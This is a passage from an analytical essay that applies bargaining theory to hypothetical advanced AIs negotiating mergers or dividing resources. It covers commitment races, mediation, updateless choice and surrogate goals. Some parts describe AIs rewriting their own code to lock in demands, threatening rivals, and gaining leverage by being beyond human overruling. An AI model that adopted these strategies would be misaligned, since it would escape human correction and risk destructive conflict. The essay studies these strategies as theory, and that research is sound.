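By contrast, adding traders to a market makes it more efficient. Cramton and colleagues cite a result by Gresik and Satterthwaite for buyers and sellers who each trade one unit and whose values are uniformly distributed. A single pair achieves 84% of the possible gains from trade, while a market with six traders on each side achieves 99.31%. No trader in such a market has a veto, since anyone who asks too much loses the deal to a competitor. Efficiency therefore depends on whether the parties are replaceable. AIs with similar resources that are looking for partners would be closer to a market,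 while a merger that must include every powerful AI to end their rivalry would be closer to Mailath and Postlewaite's case.

*Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) compares majority rule with unanimity rule. In its model, a proposer has two chances to win agreement from two responders, each with a private disagreement payoff. The proposer needs one responder to agree under majority rule and both under unanimity rule.

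Under unanimity, a responder benefits from appearing to have a high disagreement payoff, because the proposer will have to offer it more. It therefore has a reason to reject a first offer that it would otherwise accept. Under majority rule, appearing this way is a disadvantage, because the proposer will make its offer to the responder that will accept less. Proposers thus have to offer responders more under unanimity, and wasteful delay and disagreement are more likely.

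A group of AIs could not just adopt majority rule, because a merger needs the consent of everyone whose resources it takes. The contracts described earlier that take effect even if some parties don't sign would also remove the reward for appearing hard to please, but they encourage free riding.

### Settlements that always keep the peace

A merger that replaces a conflict is always efficient, because fighting destroys something. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore doesn't apply, since it covers sales that might not be efficient. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) shows that agreement can still be impossible if the parties don't know each other's strength.

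In their model, two parties can divide a prize worth 1 peacefully or fight over it. Fighting leaves only a fraction θ of the prize, which goes to the winner. Each party knows its own strength but not the other's. A settlement procedure that always keeps the peace exists if and only if

θ × (P₁ + P₂) ≤ 1

Here P₁ is the probability of winning that the first party would expect if it were as strong as it could be, and P₂ is the same for the second party. As with hidden costs, a procedure that never leads to a fight must give a party the same amount on average whatever it claims, because otherwise the party would always make the most profitable claim. That amount must also satisfy the party at its strongest, so the two strongest types together can't expect more than 1 from fighting.

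Suppose each AI is equally likely to be weak or strong and doesn't know the other's type. A strong AI beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two AIs of the same type have even chances. A strong AI then expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If both are strong, their probabilities add up to 1.3, so peace can be guaranteed only if θ is at most 1/1.3, or about 0.77. This means that conflict must destroy at least about 23% of the prize for peace to be guaranteed.

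Agreement is harder to guarantee when the AIs are probably weak, because a strong AI is then more confident of meeting a weak opponent. If each AI is 80% likely to be weak, agreement can be guaranteed only if conflict would destroy at least 32% of the prize. If each is 20% likely to be weak, 11% is enough. Bester and Wärneryd also show that greater uncertainty about strength makes agreement harder to guarantee, provided extra strength has diminishing returns in a fight. If conflict would destroy more than half the prize, both AIs would always prefer an even split to fighting.

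These numbers apply to guaranteed peace, and parties without a guarantee may still settle most of the time. But as the damage from fighting approaches zero, a lower bound on the probability of conflict under any procedure approaches the probability that at least one party is stronger than the weakest it could be, which is 75% in the example. Advanced AIs that could seize each other's resources almost intact would therefore be among the least likely to settle.

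Bester and Wärneryd assume that a party decides whether to take part before it sees the terms and must then accept them. Fey and Ramsay (2009), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, let each side go to war at any time, even after drawing conclusions from the offer it receives. When the odds of winning are hidden, peace can still be guaranteed only if the combined cost of war is high enough. In the example, if fighting cost each AI 0.1 whoever won, a strong AI would expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from fighting. Two strong AIs would want 1.1 in total from a prize of 1, so an outsider would have to add 0.1 to guarantee peace. In some cases, the subsidy must be as large as the prize itself.

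A procedure could destroy part of the prize whenever somebody claims to be strong, in order to discourage false claims. Fey and Ramsay prove that this never makes it possible to guarantee peace where it was otherwise impossible.

### What a mediator can add

When no procedure can guarantee peace, the choice of procedure still affects how often peace fails. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares direct talks, a mediator who can only make recommendations, and an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. The paper's formulas, applied to the example above with θ = 0.8, give the following results.

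| Procedure | Split when a strong AI meets a weak one | Two strong AIs fight | Overall chance of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of direct talks | 0.64–0.36 | 82% of the time | 79% |
| Mediator | 0.64–0.36 (69% of the time) or 0.5–0.5 (31%) | 57% of the time | 86% |
| Arbitrator | 0.60–0.40 | 57% of the time | 86% |

Weak AIs always split the prize evenly with each other. If the AIs exchange no information about their strength, the chance of peace is at most 50%. All three procedures discourage a weak AI from bluffing by making fights more likely between AIs that claim to be strong.

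The mediator matches the arbitrator by keeping a strong AI uncertain about its opponent's strength. A strong AI would get 0.64 by fighting an opponent it knew to be weak, so it would reject an even split. But the mediator also recommends an even split to some pairs of strong AIs, so a strong AI that receives this recommendation thinks its opponent is weak with a probability of about 42%. It expects 0.42 × 0.64 + 0.58 × 0.4 = 0.5 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse. In direct talks, a weak AI that admits its weakness reveals it to its opponent, so it has more reason to lie. Deterring weak AIs from lying then requires a greater risk of war.

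The mediator must talk to each side privately and keep what it learns confidential. It must also be able to commit to walking out, which in the example it does in 57% of cases where both AIs claim to be strong. A mediator that always tried for one more compromise would remove the penalty for bluffing, and Hörner and colleagues find that it might then do no better than direct talks. They prove mediation's advantage only over simple forms of direct talks, and longer exchanges might narrow the gap. The advantage also depends on what information is private. They note that Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from a confidential mediator when the private information concerned only the costs of war.

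A program could make a good mediator of this kind. Its code could set in advance the probability of walking out, and it could run inside the protected hardware that Schlegel and Sun propose for negotiations. Both AIs would have to trust that hardware, but neither would have to reveal its strength to the other or obey the program's recommendation.

### Which assumptions hold for AI systems

These results apply however skilled the negotiators are, because they cover every equilibrium of every procedure that fits their assumptions. A superintelligent buyer and seller with evenly spread private values would still secure at most 84% of the gains from trade. Advanced AIs could do better only by changing the assumptions, most obviously by proving what they know, so that they can't lie about it.

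The theorems also don't imply that AIs will generally refuse to merge. With two parties, the deals that fail are mostly those with little to gain, unlike a merger that ends a very destructive rivalry. Mailath and Postlewaite's result is a stronger reason to doubt that AIs will merge, but it concerns a single decision that needs everyone's consent. It doesn't rule out mergers in pairs, though these bring the problems of partial coalitions, which arise even under complete information.

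It may also be too optimistic to assume that both parties know the probabilities of the possible values, which the best procedures depend on. Cramton and colleagues regret that even their simple auction needs side payments based on these probabilities when the shares are unequal. AIs considering the first merger of its kind would have no record to estimate the probabilities from, so they could do worse than the theoretical limit.

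However, AIs' private information may be correlated. Two systems trained on similar data by similar methods may have similar abilities, so each could partly check the other's claims against what it knows about itself. Economists have shown that with correlated information, well-designed payments can make trade fully efficient, but this requires contracts that the parties can't abandon. Fey and Ramsay find that if each side can go to war at any time, correlation doesn't remove the inefficiency.

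The timing of the agreement may be easier to change. All the theorems assume that each party decides whether to take part after learning its private information. In the conflict example, an AI that doesn't yet know its own strength expects 0.4 from fighting, because the two sides have even chances at a prize reduced to 0.8. Both AIs would therefore sign a binding agreement to split the prize evenly. An AI that later learned it was strong would expect 0.52 from fighting and want to withdraw, so an early agreement works only if the AIs can bind themselves before learning their own strength.

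## Commitment races

A negotiator can win a larger share by binding itself before the talks begin. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gives the example of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer if he merely says he won't pay more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price plus the forfeit would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

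Schelling concluded that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Union leaders may stir up their members before wage talks so much that the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted less than they asked for. A government may negotiate under a law that its legislature can't change in time. An AI could have a program with fixed instructions negotiate for it, or rewrite itself to reject any merger that gives its goals less than 60% of the successor's resources.

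The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment and nobody can easily undo it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would get nothing. If an AI commits by rewriting itself, there is no third party for its rival to pay.

Schelling then imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" binds the speaker absolutely. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side prefers a poor deal to none. If only some people can bind themselves this way, they have an advantage, which an AI that humans can overrule would lack. If the two sides bargain by letter and a commitment takes effect on signing, each may sign an incompatible commitment before the other's letter arrives, and then no deal is possible. A negotiator known to be out of reach has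 an advantage, because no letter can arrive in time to deter it.

### Committing before learning about the other side

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents that choose only by expected consequences, and don't care how their options came about, would feel pressure to commit as early as possible. He called such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely decides what the other does.

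Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An AI that has worked out its rival's commitments will adapt to them, while one that hasn't yet thought about its rival can't be influenced by it. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit before it has studied the other, and even before it has thought much about bargaining, although together they would do better if they learned more before committing. Kokotajlo adds that an agent that adopts an updateless decision theory, as Dai thought merging AIs might, in effect makes many commitments at once.

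In his example, two AIs each modify themselves to resist and punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The two standards can clash. Suppose that A and B can divide 100 units of resources and get nothing if they fight. Each values a unit at 1, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands total 116.7, and each sees the other as the bully. If they had adopted each other's standards, their demands would have totalled only 83.3.

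One objection is that clever AIs would see such disasters coming. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit while they still know too little to foresee them. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He answers that an AI can make a devastating and permanent commitment by changing its code, that others may find such a commitment easier to believe than a person's, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. He also doubts that reputation will restrain AIs as much as it restrains people. Reputation would restrain them least in a merger of the last two powerful systems, since neither would have anyone else to bargain with afterwards.

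A third objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for this argument would also fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he isn't certain the problem is big.

The argument is weaker if AIs can't read one another, because a commitment can't influence a rival that never learns about it. Tools that let AIs inspect each other's code would help them disclose private information, but would also make an early commitment more valuable. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, commitments triggered by a few agents could also cascade through a network and do far more damage than the original ones.

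### A demand game with 100 at stake

A small game shows how strong the temptation is. Two AIs, A and B, have to divide 100. Each binds itself to demand either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 60, both get nothing. Otherwise each gets what it demanded. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |

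Suppose B demands 60 with probability p. A's expected payoff is 60 × (1 − p) if it demands 60, while it gets 40 for certain if it demands 40. Demanding 60 therefore has the higher expected payoff when p is below 1/3.

If A can show B its commitment before B chooses, A demands 60 and B settles for 40, so going first is worth 20 more than going second. If neither can see the other's choice, in the symmetric equilibrium each demands 60 a third of the time. One time in nine, both demand 60 and get nothing. Four times in nine, both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. Each AI gets 40 on average, the same as it would get by always demanding 40.

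Larger demands make the outcome worse. If the choice is between 80 and 20, demanding 80 is the better choice as long as the other AI does so less than three quarters of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, both demand 80 in 56% of cases, and each gets only 20 on average. Clashes also become more common when they do less damage. If the AIs in the original game could stay separate with 20 each after a clash, demanding 60 would be the better choice as long as the other AI did so less than half the time, and they would clash one time in four. AIs that can manage fairly well without a merger may therefore be more likely to fail to agree on its terms.

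In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk described how such a clash could happen between AIs. Suppose each of two AIs can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but needs time to verify that the other has done so. Both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done. Schelling's exchange of letters has the same problem, and faster messages don't solve it as long as committing is quicker than verifying.

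An AI could instead demand 60 but promise to back down if it finds the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why AIs may refuse to make this promise. If B can see that A will back down, B does best by demanding 60 unconditionally, and A ends up with 40. A can foresee this, so it makes its own demand unconditional too.

The promise does some good if neither AI can see the other's choice in time. Suppose two AIs split the 100 evenly if both have promised to back down. If B is firm with probability p, A expects 60 × (1 − p) from being firm and 40p + 50 × (1 − p) from making the promise. Being firm is better when p is below 1/5, so in the symmetric equilibrium each AI is firm with probability 1/5, and they clash one time in 25 instead of one in nine. Some clashes remain because being firm is better against a partner that is likely to back down, so some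 proposed remedies try to reduce the damage from clashes instead.

People seem to exploit the power to commit less than they could. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who were about to receive an offer could first commit to rejecting low ones. In one version, only the receiver could commit, which gave her the same incentives as someone making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Receivers used commitments to gain, but they demanded less than theory predicts and less than people who made such offers. An AI trained to maximise its own payoff might not show the same restraint.

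### Commitments that may not hold

An AI's commitment to a demand can fail, since its owners might overrule it or a loophole in its code might let it accept less. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built a model of Schelling's argument that allows for this. Two bargainers make their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Crawford found that the bargainers can usually reach an efficient outcome if commitments are likely to hold, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if commitments are likely enough to fail.

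*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) presents a simpler version of the model that makes it easier to see why weak commitments make disagreement unavoidable. A side that backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize, and each side's commitment holds with probability q. Suppose q is 20%, both sides initially demand 50 out of 100, and one side, A, considers raising its demand to 60.

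| A's commitment | B's commitment | Probability | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Fails | 16% | 60 |
| Fails | Holds | 16% | 50 |
| Fails | Fails | 64% | 55 |
| Holds | Holds | 4% | 0 |

When both commitments fail, each side accepts the other's offer and they share the 10 left over, so A gets 55. A expects 52.8 overall, more than 50, so the even split isn't stable. If commitments held 60% of the time, A would expect only 35.2 from demanding 60, because both commitments would hold in 36% of cases.

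Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement if q is below a half. More reliable commitments make an even split possible, but they don't guarantee it. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which each side demands a fraction (1 + q)/2 of the prize and they fail to agree with probability q². In this equilibrium, if q is 20%, both sides demand 60% of the prize, fail to agree 4% of the time and expect 48% each. If q is 60%, both demand 80% and lose everything 36% of the time.

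These results depend on backing down being either free or prohibitively costly. Dutta also studies costs that can take any value in a range and that both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. If A demands more, B loses more by conceding and is more likely to stand firm, which weakens A's position. If both sides face the same cost, disagreement can't occur in equilibrium. In Dutta's later *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, each side's ability to commit also depends on what both sides demand, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once.

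An AI that stakes its reputation on a demand is closer to Dutta's more hopeful case, because giving way a little damages its reputation less than giving way a lot. An AI that has changed its code so that it can't accept less than 60 is closer to Crawford's case. All-or-nothing commitments are likely to be more common among AIs than among people, who can rarely make them.

*Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a survey by Miettinen (2022), concludes that costly commitments of uncertain success can make inefficiency unavoidable even when the parties have complete information, with no secrets about their strength or values.

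### When everyone has to agree

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) extends the analysis to three or more parties. At the start of each round, every party declares the least it will accept. Each declaration binds for that round with probability ρ; otherwise, the party can accept less. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division and the others vote. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and the delay reduces everyone's payoff.

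Under a unanimity rule, there is always an inefficient equilibrium in which each party demands the most it could get if all the other commitments failed. Suppose three AIs divide 100, each commitment has a 50% chance of holding and the discount factor is 0.9. Each AI demands about 45 but would accept about 27 if its commitment failed, so a deal is possible only when at least two commitments fail. This happens in half of all rounds, and the AIs lose about 9% of the surplus to delay. No AI gains by asking for less. For a deal to be possible when its own commitment and one other hold, an AI would have to lower its demand to about 27, the amount left after the other two take their shares. That is no more than it expects from waiting for the next round.

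There may also be an efficient equilibrium, in which each AI demands a third and they agree at once. When one AI's commitment fails, that AI will accept 30 instead of 33.3, and the proposer keeps the difference of 3.3. Another AI can try to capture this amount by demanding 36.7. Provided its own commitment holds, it gains 3.3 if it isn't the proposer and at least one other commitment fails, which has a probability of (2/3)(1 − ρ²). It loses 3.3 if both other commitments hold, because then there is no deal in that round. The higher demand pays if

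(2/3)(1 − ρ²) > ρ²

which is true when ρ is below about 63%. Miettinen and Vanberg show that with n parties, every equilibrium is inefficient when

ρ < ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1))

This threshold rises with the number of parties. In a larger group, at least one commitment is more likely to fail, so a party that asks for a little more is more likely to get it. The last two columns of the table describe the inefficient equilibrium when half of all commitments hold and the discount factor is 0.9.

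| Number of AIs | How often commitments must hold for an efficient equilibrium | Chance of a deal in each round | Share of the surplus the AIs keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 82% | 19% | 70% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 10% |

The inefficiency disappears under any voting rule weaker than unanimity, even one that requires the consent of all parties but one. The proposer leaves out whoever asks for the most, so the parties undercut one another until nobody demands more than it expects from waiting. They then agree at once, but whoever is left out gets nothing. With five AIs, an all-but-one rule, a discount factor of 0.9 and a surplus of 100, the proposer keeps 46, three AIs get 18 each and the fifth gets 0.

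Miettinen and Vanberg see the same pattern in international organisations. European Union decisions in sensitive areas have stalled since the 2004 enlargement. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, which requires every member's consent to admit a new one, Turkey's president took a tough public stance that observers interpreted as an attempt to extract concessions. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since a larger membership also brings more real disagreements.

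A grand coalition formed by consent requires unanimous agreement. If ten AIs negotiate a single merger, every equilibrium in this model is inefficient unless commitments hold at least 92% of the time, and an inefficient equilibrium remains even then. The European Union could drop unanimity because its members would still be bound by the outcome of a vote, but a merger needs the consent of everyone whose resources it takes. The ten AIs could agree beforehand to obey a vote, but that agreement would also need everyone's consent.

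An efficient deal is easier to reach when AIs merge in pairs. For two parties, Miettinen and Vanberg's model has an efficient equilibrium if commitments hold at least a third of the time. But AIs that merged in pairs would face the difficulties of partial coalitions described earlier.

### Fast negotiation and durable commitments

Miettinen and Vanberg also consider very short rounds. If commitments fail at a steady rate over time, any given commitment will almost certainly last through such a round. Trying to profit from another party's failed commitment then almost never works, so an efficient equilibrium always exists. The most aggressive equilibrium also still exists, but its payoffs fall towards zero because several commitments almost never fail in the same round.

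There is also an equilibrium in which a deal needs only one commitment to fail. In the limit of very fast negotiation, the parties keep a fraction

λn / (r + λn)

of the surplus, where λ is the rate at which each commitment fails, n is the number of parties and r is the rate at which they discount the future. Suppose three AIs discount the future at 5% a year. If a commitment lasts a year on average, they keep 98% of the surplus. If it lasts a century, they keep 37.5%.

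AIs that negotiate quickly can therefore avoid waste if they all expect one another to make moderate demands. If they expect aggressive demands, a commitment written into an AI's code could last much longer than a human promise and waste much more. The model lets the parties choose new commitments in every round, which an AI that had permanently changed its own goals could not do. Its choice would be closer to the single round of the 60-40 game.

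### Repeated bargaining and the last deal

Repeated dealings may give parties a reason to make moderate demands. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new surplus each period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a share of at least a half. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus as they did when they last agreed, so each agreement sets a precedent for the next.

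If agreements set no precedent, players who commit always demand the whole surplus. Committing to one's existing share or less wastes money, because staying flexible gives at least as much. A player therefore commits only to more than their existing share. Such a commitment succeeds only when the other player is flexible, so the player may as well demand everything.

If agreements do set precedents, Pei proves that there are equilibria in which both players demand exactly half in almost every period, as long as they are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. Each player is nearly always committed to its half, so demanding everything nearly always leads to a clash. A player could avoid the loss from committing by staying flexible, but the other player occasionally demands everything. If that happened while the first player was flexible, it would lose this period's share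 and set a precedent that could leave it with almost nothing afterwards. These equilibria don't rely on threats to destroy large amounts of value, which the players might want to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out.

The same game has worse equilibria, including some in which the players clash in almost every period once one of them has won the whole surplus. Still, Pei's result suggests that AIs that trade for years could settle into fair demands even though both can bind themselves. The result is much less helpful for the merger itself, because a complete merger leaves the original AIs with no further surplus to divide. Neither has to worry about the precedent it sets, and each can gain by committing to a larger share of that last deal.

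## Proposed ways out of commitment races

Some proposed remedies try to make aggressive commitments unprofitable. Others accept that commitments will sometimes clash and try to limit the damage.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

A negotiator who accepts any offer better than nothing will receive bad offers, but one who refuses anything below a fair share gets nothing whenever the other side has a slightly different idea of fairness. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a rule between these extremes. His *Ultimatum Game* (2016) describes a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing.

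Suppose $5 each is fair and the proposer keeps $6. The responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so the proposer gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. In general, if the proposer keeps $x, where x is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/x. The table compares this rule with people's behaviour in one set of experiments.

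| Offer to the responder | Accepted under the rule | Accepted by people | Proposer's average payoff with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers more than the rule requires. Yudkowsky thinks this may make sense when some responders accept low offers too readily. Suppose a proposer splitting $10 offers $3. If every responder accepts with a probability of 70%, the proposer expects $4.90, which is less than the $5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts with a probability of 90% instead, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. Rejecting low offers just often enough to make them unprofitable therefore deters greed only if nearly everyone does it.

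The rule also applies to a rival that has already bound itself. If A has committed to 60 out of 100, B still agrees only about five times in six, and A expects just under 50. If failure leaves each AI with 20 instead of nothing, B must refuse more often, accepting with a probability just under 3/4, because 3/4 × 60 + 1/4 × 20 = 50. Yudkowsky would apply the rule even to a simple program that can't accept less than $9, provided somebody designed it that way. Otherwise an AI could gain by turning itself into such a program. But nobody should refuse a poor field's harvest as "unfair", since no one chose the low yield. B therefore has to work out whether its rival's inflexibility was a choice.

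Under this rule, disagreements about fairness can still prevent a merger, but less often than if each AI refused every offer it considered unfair. In the earlier example of clashing standards, A thought it deserved 66.7 and B thought 50 each was fair. If A proposes its own terms, B accepts with a probability just under 50/66.7, or 75%. The AIs then merge about three times in four, whereas two AIs bound to their own standards would certainly fight. If A demanded only 51, they would merge 98% of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that an unfair offer may also be an honest mistake, which is another reason not to retaliate harder.

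An inflated standard doesn't help the AI that holds it. Suppose A thinks it deserves 60 and B thinks 50 each is fair. When A proposes 60 for itself, it expects to get just under 50. When B proposes an even split, A thinks B should have kept only 40, so A accepts with a probability of about 40/50 and expects to get about 40. With B's standard, A would get 50 in both cases.

Yudkowsky's rule deliberately sacrifices some value. He proposed it after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no reason to lie about their utility functions. If the last two powerful AIs were negotiating a merger, a one-in-six chance of refusal could mean a one-in-six chance of war. It is also unclear whether an AI that often meets refusals should revise its idea of fairness. If it does, others may exploit it again, but otherwise the losses continue.

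Critics also object that the rule deters only rivals that take it into account. An AI may have committed to 60 long before, because it expected most others to give way. It may also have avoided learning otherwise for fear of losing bargaining power. Kokotajlo accepts that an AI following Yudkowsky's rule falls outside his original argument, which concerned agents that choose only by expected consequences. He expects AIs that deserve to be called rational to handle such cases well, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will.

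### Choosing before learning

Updateless decision theory is a more general way to resist a rival that commits first. An agent using it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, even when another action would serve it better given what it now knows.

Suppose B must split 100 with a rival, and rivals come in two kinds. Some predict B's policy and demand only what B will grant. Others insist on 60 whatever B does. If B's policy is to accept 40, it gets 40 from either kind. If its policy is to refuse anything below 50, it gets 50 from those that predict its policy and nothing from the rest. Refusing is better if B initially thinks more than 80% of rivals will predict its policy. An updateless B that started with that belief refuses even after learning that the rival in front of it will never move.

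An updateless agent has a strong position against an ordinary one. In Yudkowsky's analysis, an ordinary proposer that can simulate an updateless responder sees that the responder would reject anything below $9, so it offers $9. When both sides are updateless, neither has an obvious way to commit first. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution for this case, and suggests his rejection rule as an informal one.

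Supporters of updateless choice think it could end the race, because an agent whose policy doesn't change under pressure can safely learn about its rival. It could study the other AI for as long as it liked and look for a policy that suits both. Critics answer that the agent is safe from new information only because it has already settled its response to everything it might learn. It must rely on the beliefs it held when it knew least, and those beliefs may leave out most of what matters. If two updateless AIs both start out 90% sure that their rivals will give way, both may adopt policies of insisting on 60. If they do, they will clash when they meet, and nothing they learn about each other will prevent it.

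On this view, updatelessness moves the race into the agents' starting beliefs. The critics have the stronger argument in the general case, although AIs with sensible and similar starting beliefs might still avoid the problem. Dai, who first described the theory, has worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 and isn't sure that a good solution exists even in principle. As a more modest precaution, Kokotajlo suggests that an AI should avoid thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to until it has worked out good bargaining principles.

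### A waiting period before commitments bind

One proposal for preventing accidental clashes is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed time. The AIs publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, which records when each one arrived. Before the waiting period ends, each AI submits an encrypted decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals the decision afterwards.

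Suppose the waiting period is one minute. A publishes a demand for 60 after one second. A second later B, which hasn't seen A's demand, publishes its own demand for 60. Under the rules, only the later party can make its decision depend on the other's, so B sends the decision "withdraw if A keeps its demand". A keeps its demand, B withdraws, and they settle on 60–40. To stop either side from advertising an irrevocable decision early, the rules allow anyone who learns of a decision before the deadline to cancel the commitment.

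The ordering rule addresses a problem described earlier: when an AI promises to back down, it invites its rival to stand firm. Under this rule, only the later party can make the promise, and both know which of them that is. Another rule lets them improve on a hasty outcome. B can offer A a better arrangement if it thinks of one during the waiting period, and A may make its own decision conditional on B following through.

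The first AI to publish still gets the larger share, so the race to commit continues, though it ends less destructively. B might also stand firm despite publishing second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An AI could get round the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted intermediary to encrypt and file it. The largest difficulty is getting AIs to adopt the shared system, because one that can bind itself by rewriting its own code doesn't need it. The rules therefore work only if others refuse to honour commitments made outside the system, and when only two powerful AIs remain, no third party is left to apply that pressure.

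### The claim that superintelligence will solve it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that the race has no real time pressure. An AI can think for as long as it likes, as long as it commits before it reads or simulates the other side's commitment. Because each AI knows the other will do the same, each has reason to choose a demand that is probably compatible with the other's. The post adds a penalty proportional to the overlap between demands, so that small errors cause only small losses.

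In its example, each of two AIs commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other gets above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each, and the first penalty reduces both to 49%. Both are now two points short of their demands, so each destroys another point, and so on. The process stops when each share x satisfies

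x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

which gives x = 47. The same formula gives 20% each if both demand 60%, and nothing is left if both demand two thirds. The extra penalty is necessary because otherwise an AI could safely demand 70%. It would win if the other asked for only 30%, and it would still keep 49% if not.

The author soon lost confidence in the argument. In a note of 13 April 2025, the author gave it a 75% chance of working, because an AI might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An AI could do better by adding an exception, under which it yields to any rival that bound itself to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This avoids pointless fights and doesn't appear to encourage more demands, since those rivals couldn't have known about the exception. But if AIs generally reason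 this way, an AI that commits early and in ignorance wins, and the race begins again. The author still thinks proportional penalties could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement benefits at least one party and harms none. A compromise between two AIs that are about to clash may not qualify, because each may expect the other to back down. If A is confident of getting 60%, an even split makes it worse off by its own estimate. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) makes the same point about two people who could either receive $5 each or play chicken, in which each hopes the other will swerve first. Which option is better depends on how they would have played chicken.

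Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, model players who ask representatives to play a game for them. By default, the representatives play the original game as well as they can. The players can instead agree to restrict their representatives' options or give them different preferences. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they are certain to leave every player at least as well off as the default would have, and may leave someone better off.

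The players can do this without predicting how their representatives would play, as long as the representatives never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and play two games with the same structure in the same way. Later work uses the term "safe Pareto improvement" for any change in strategy that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever the original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the general approach as reducing the costs of conflict while continuing to bargain as if those costs were unchanged.

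### Surrogate goals

An AI with a surrogate goal cares about something its creator doesn't value, so that threats target that instead of what its creator values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B threatens to destroy some of A's data centres unless A hands over 20 units of resources. A gives in 70% of the time. When it doesn't, B carries out the threat, and A loses 50 units while B loses 10. On average A loses 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 units, and B gains 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

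Now suppose that A builds a successor that also hates the existence of platinum spheres of one exact size, and that gives in to a threat to make one as often as it gives in to the original threat. B loses 1 by making a sphere. B prefers the new threat, because it now gains 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 1 = 13.7. A's original goals lose only the 14 from giving in, since nobody needed the platinum. Both are better off, and A hasn't become easier to extort, apart from a very small incentive for B to ask for more. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that A doesn't need to change its preferences broadly, because a policy of conceding to the substitute threat as often as to the original one is enough.

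B must be able to see that the successor will respond to the substitute threat as it would to the real one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this seems to require a lot of transparency into how the successor makes decisions. They therefore look for improvements that rely only on promises that others can check afterwards.

### Playing a substitute game

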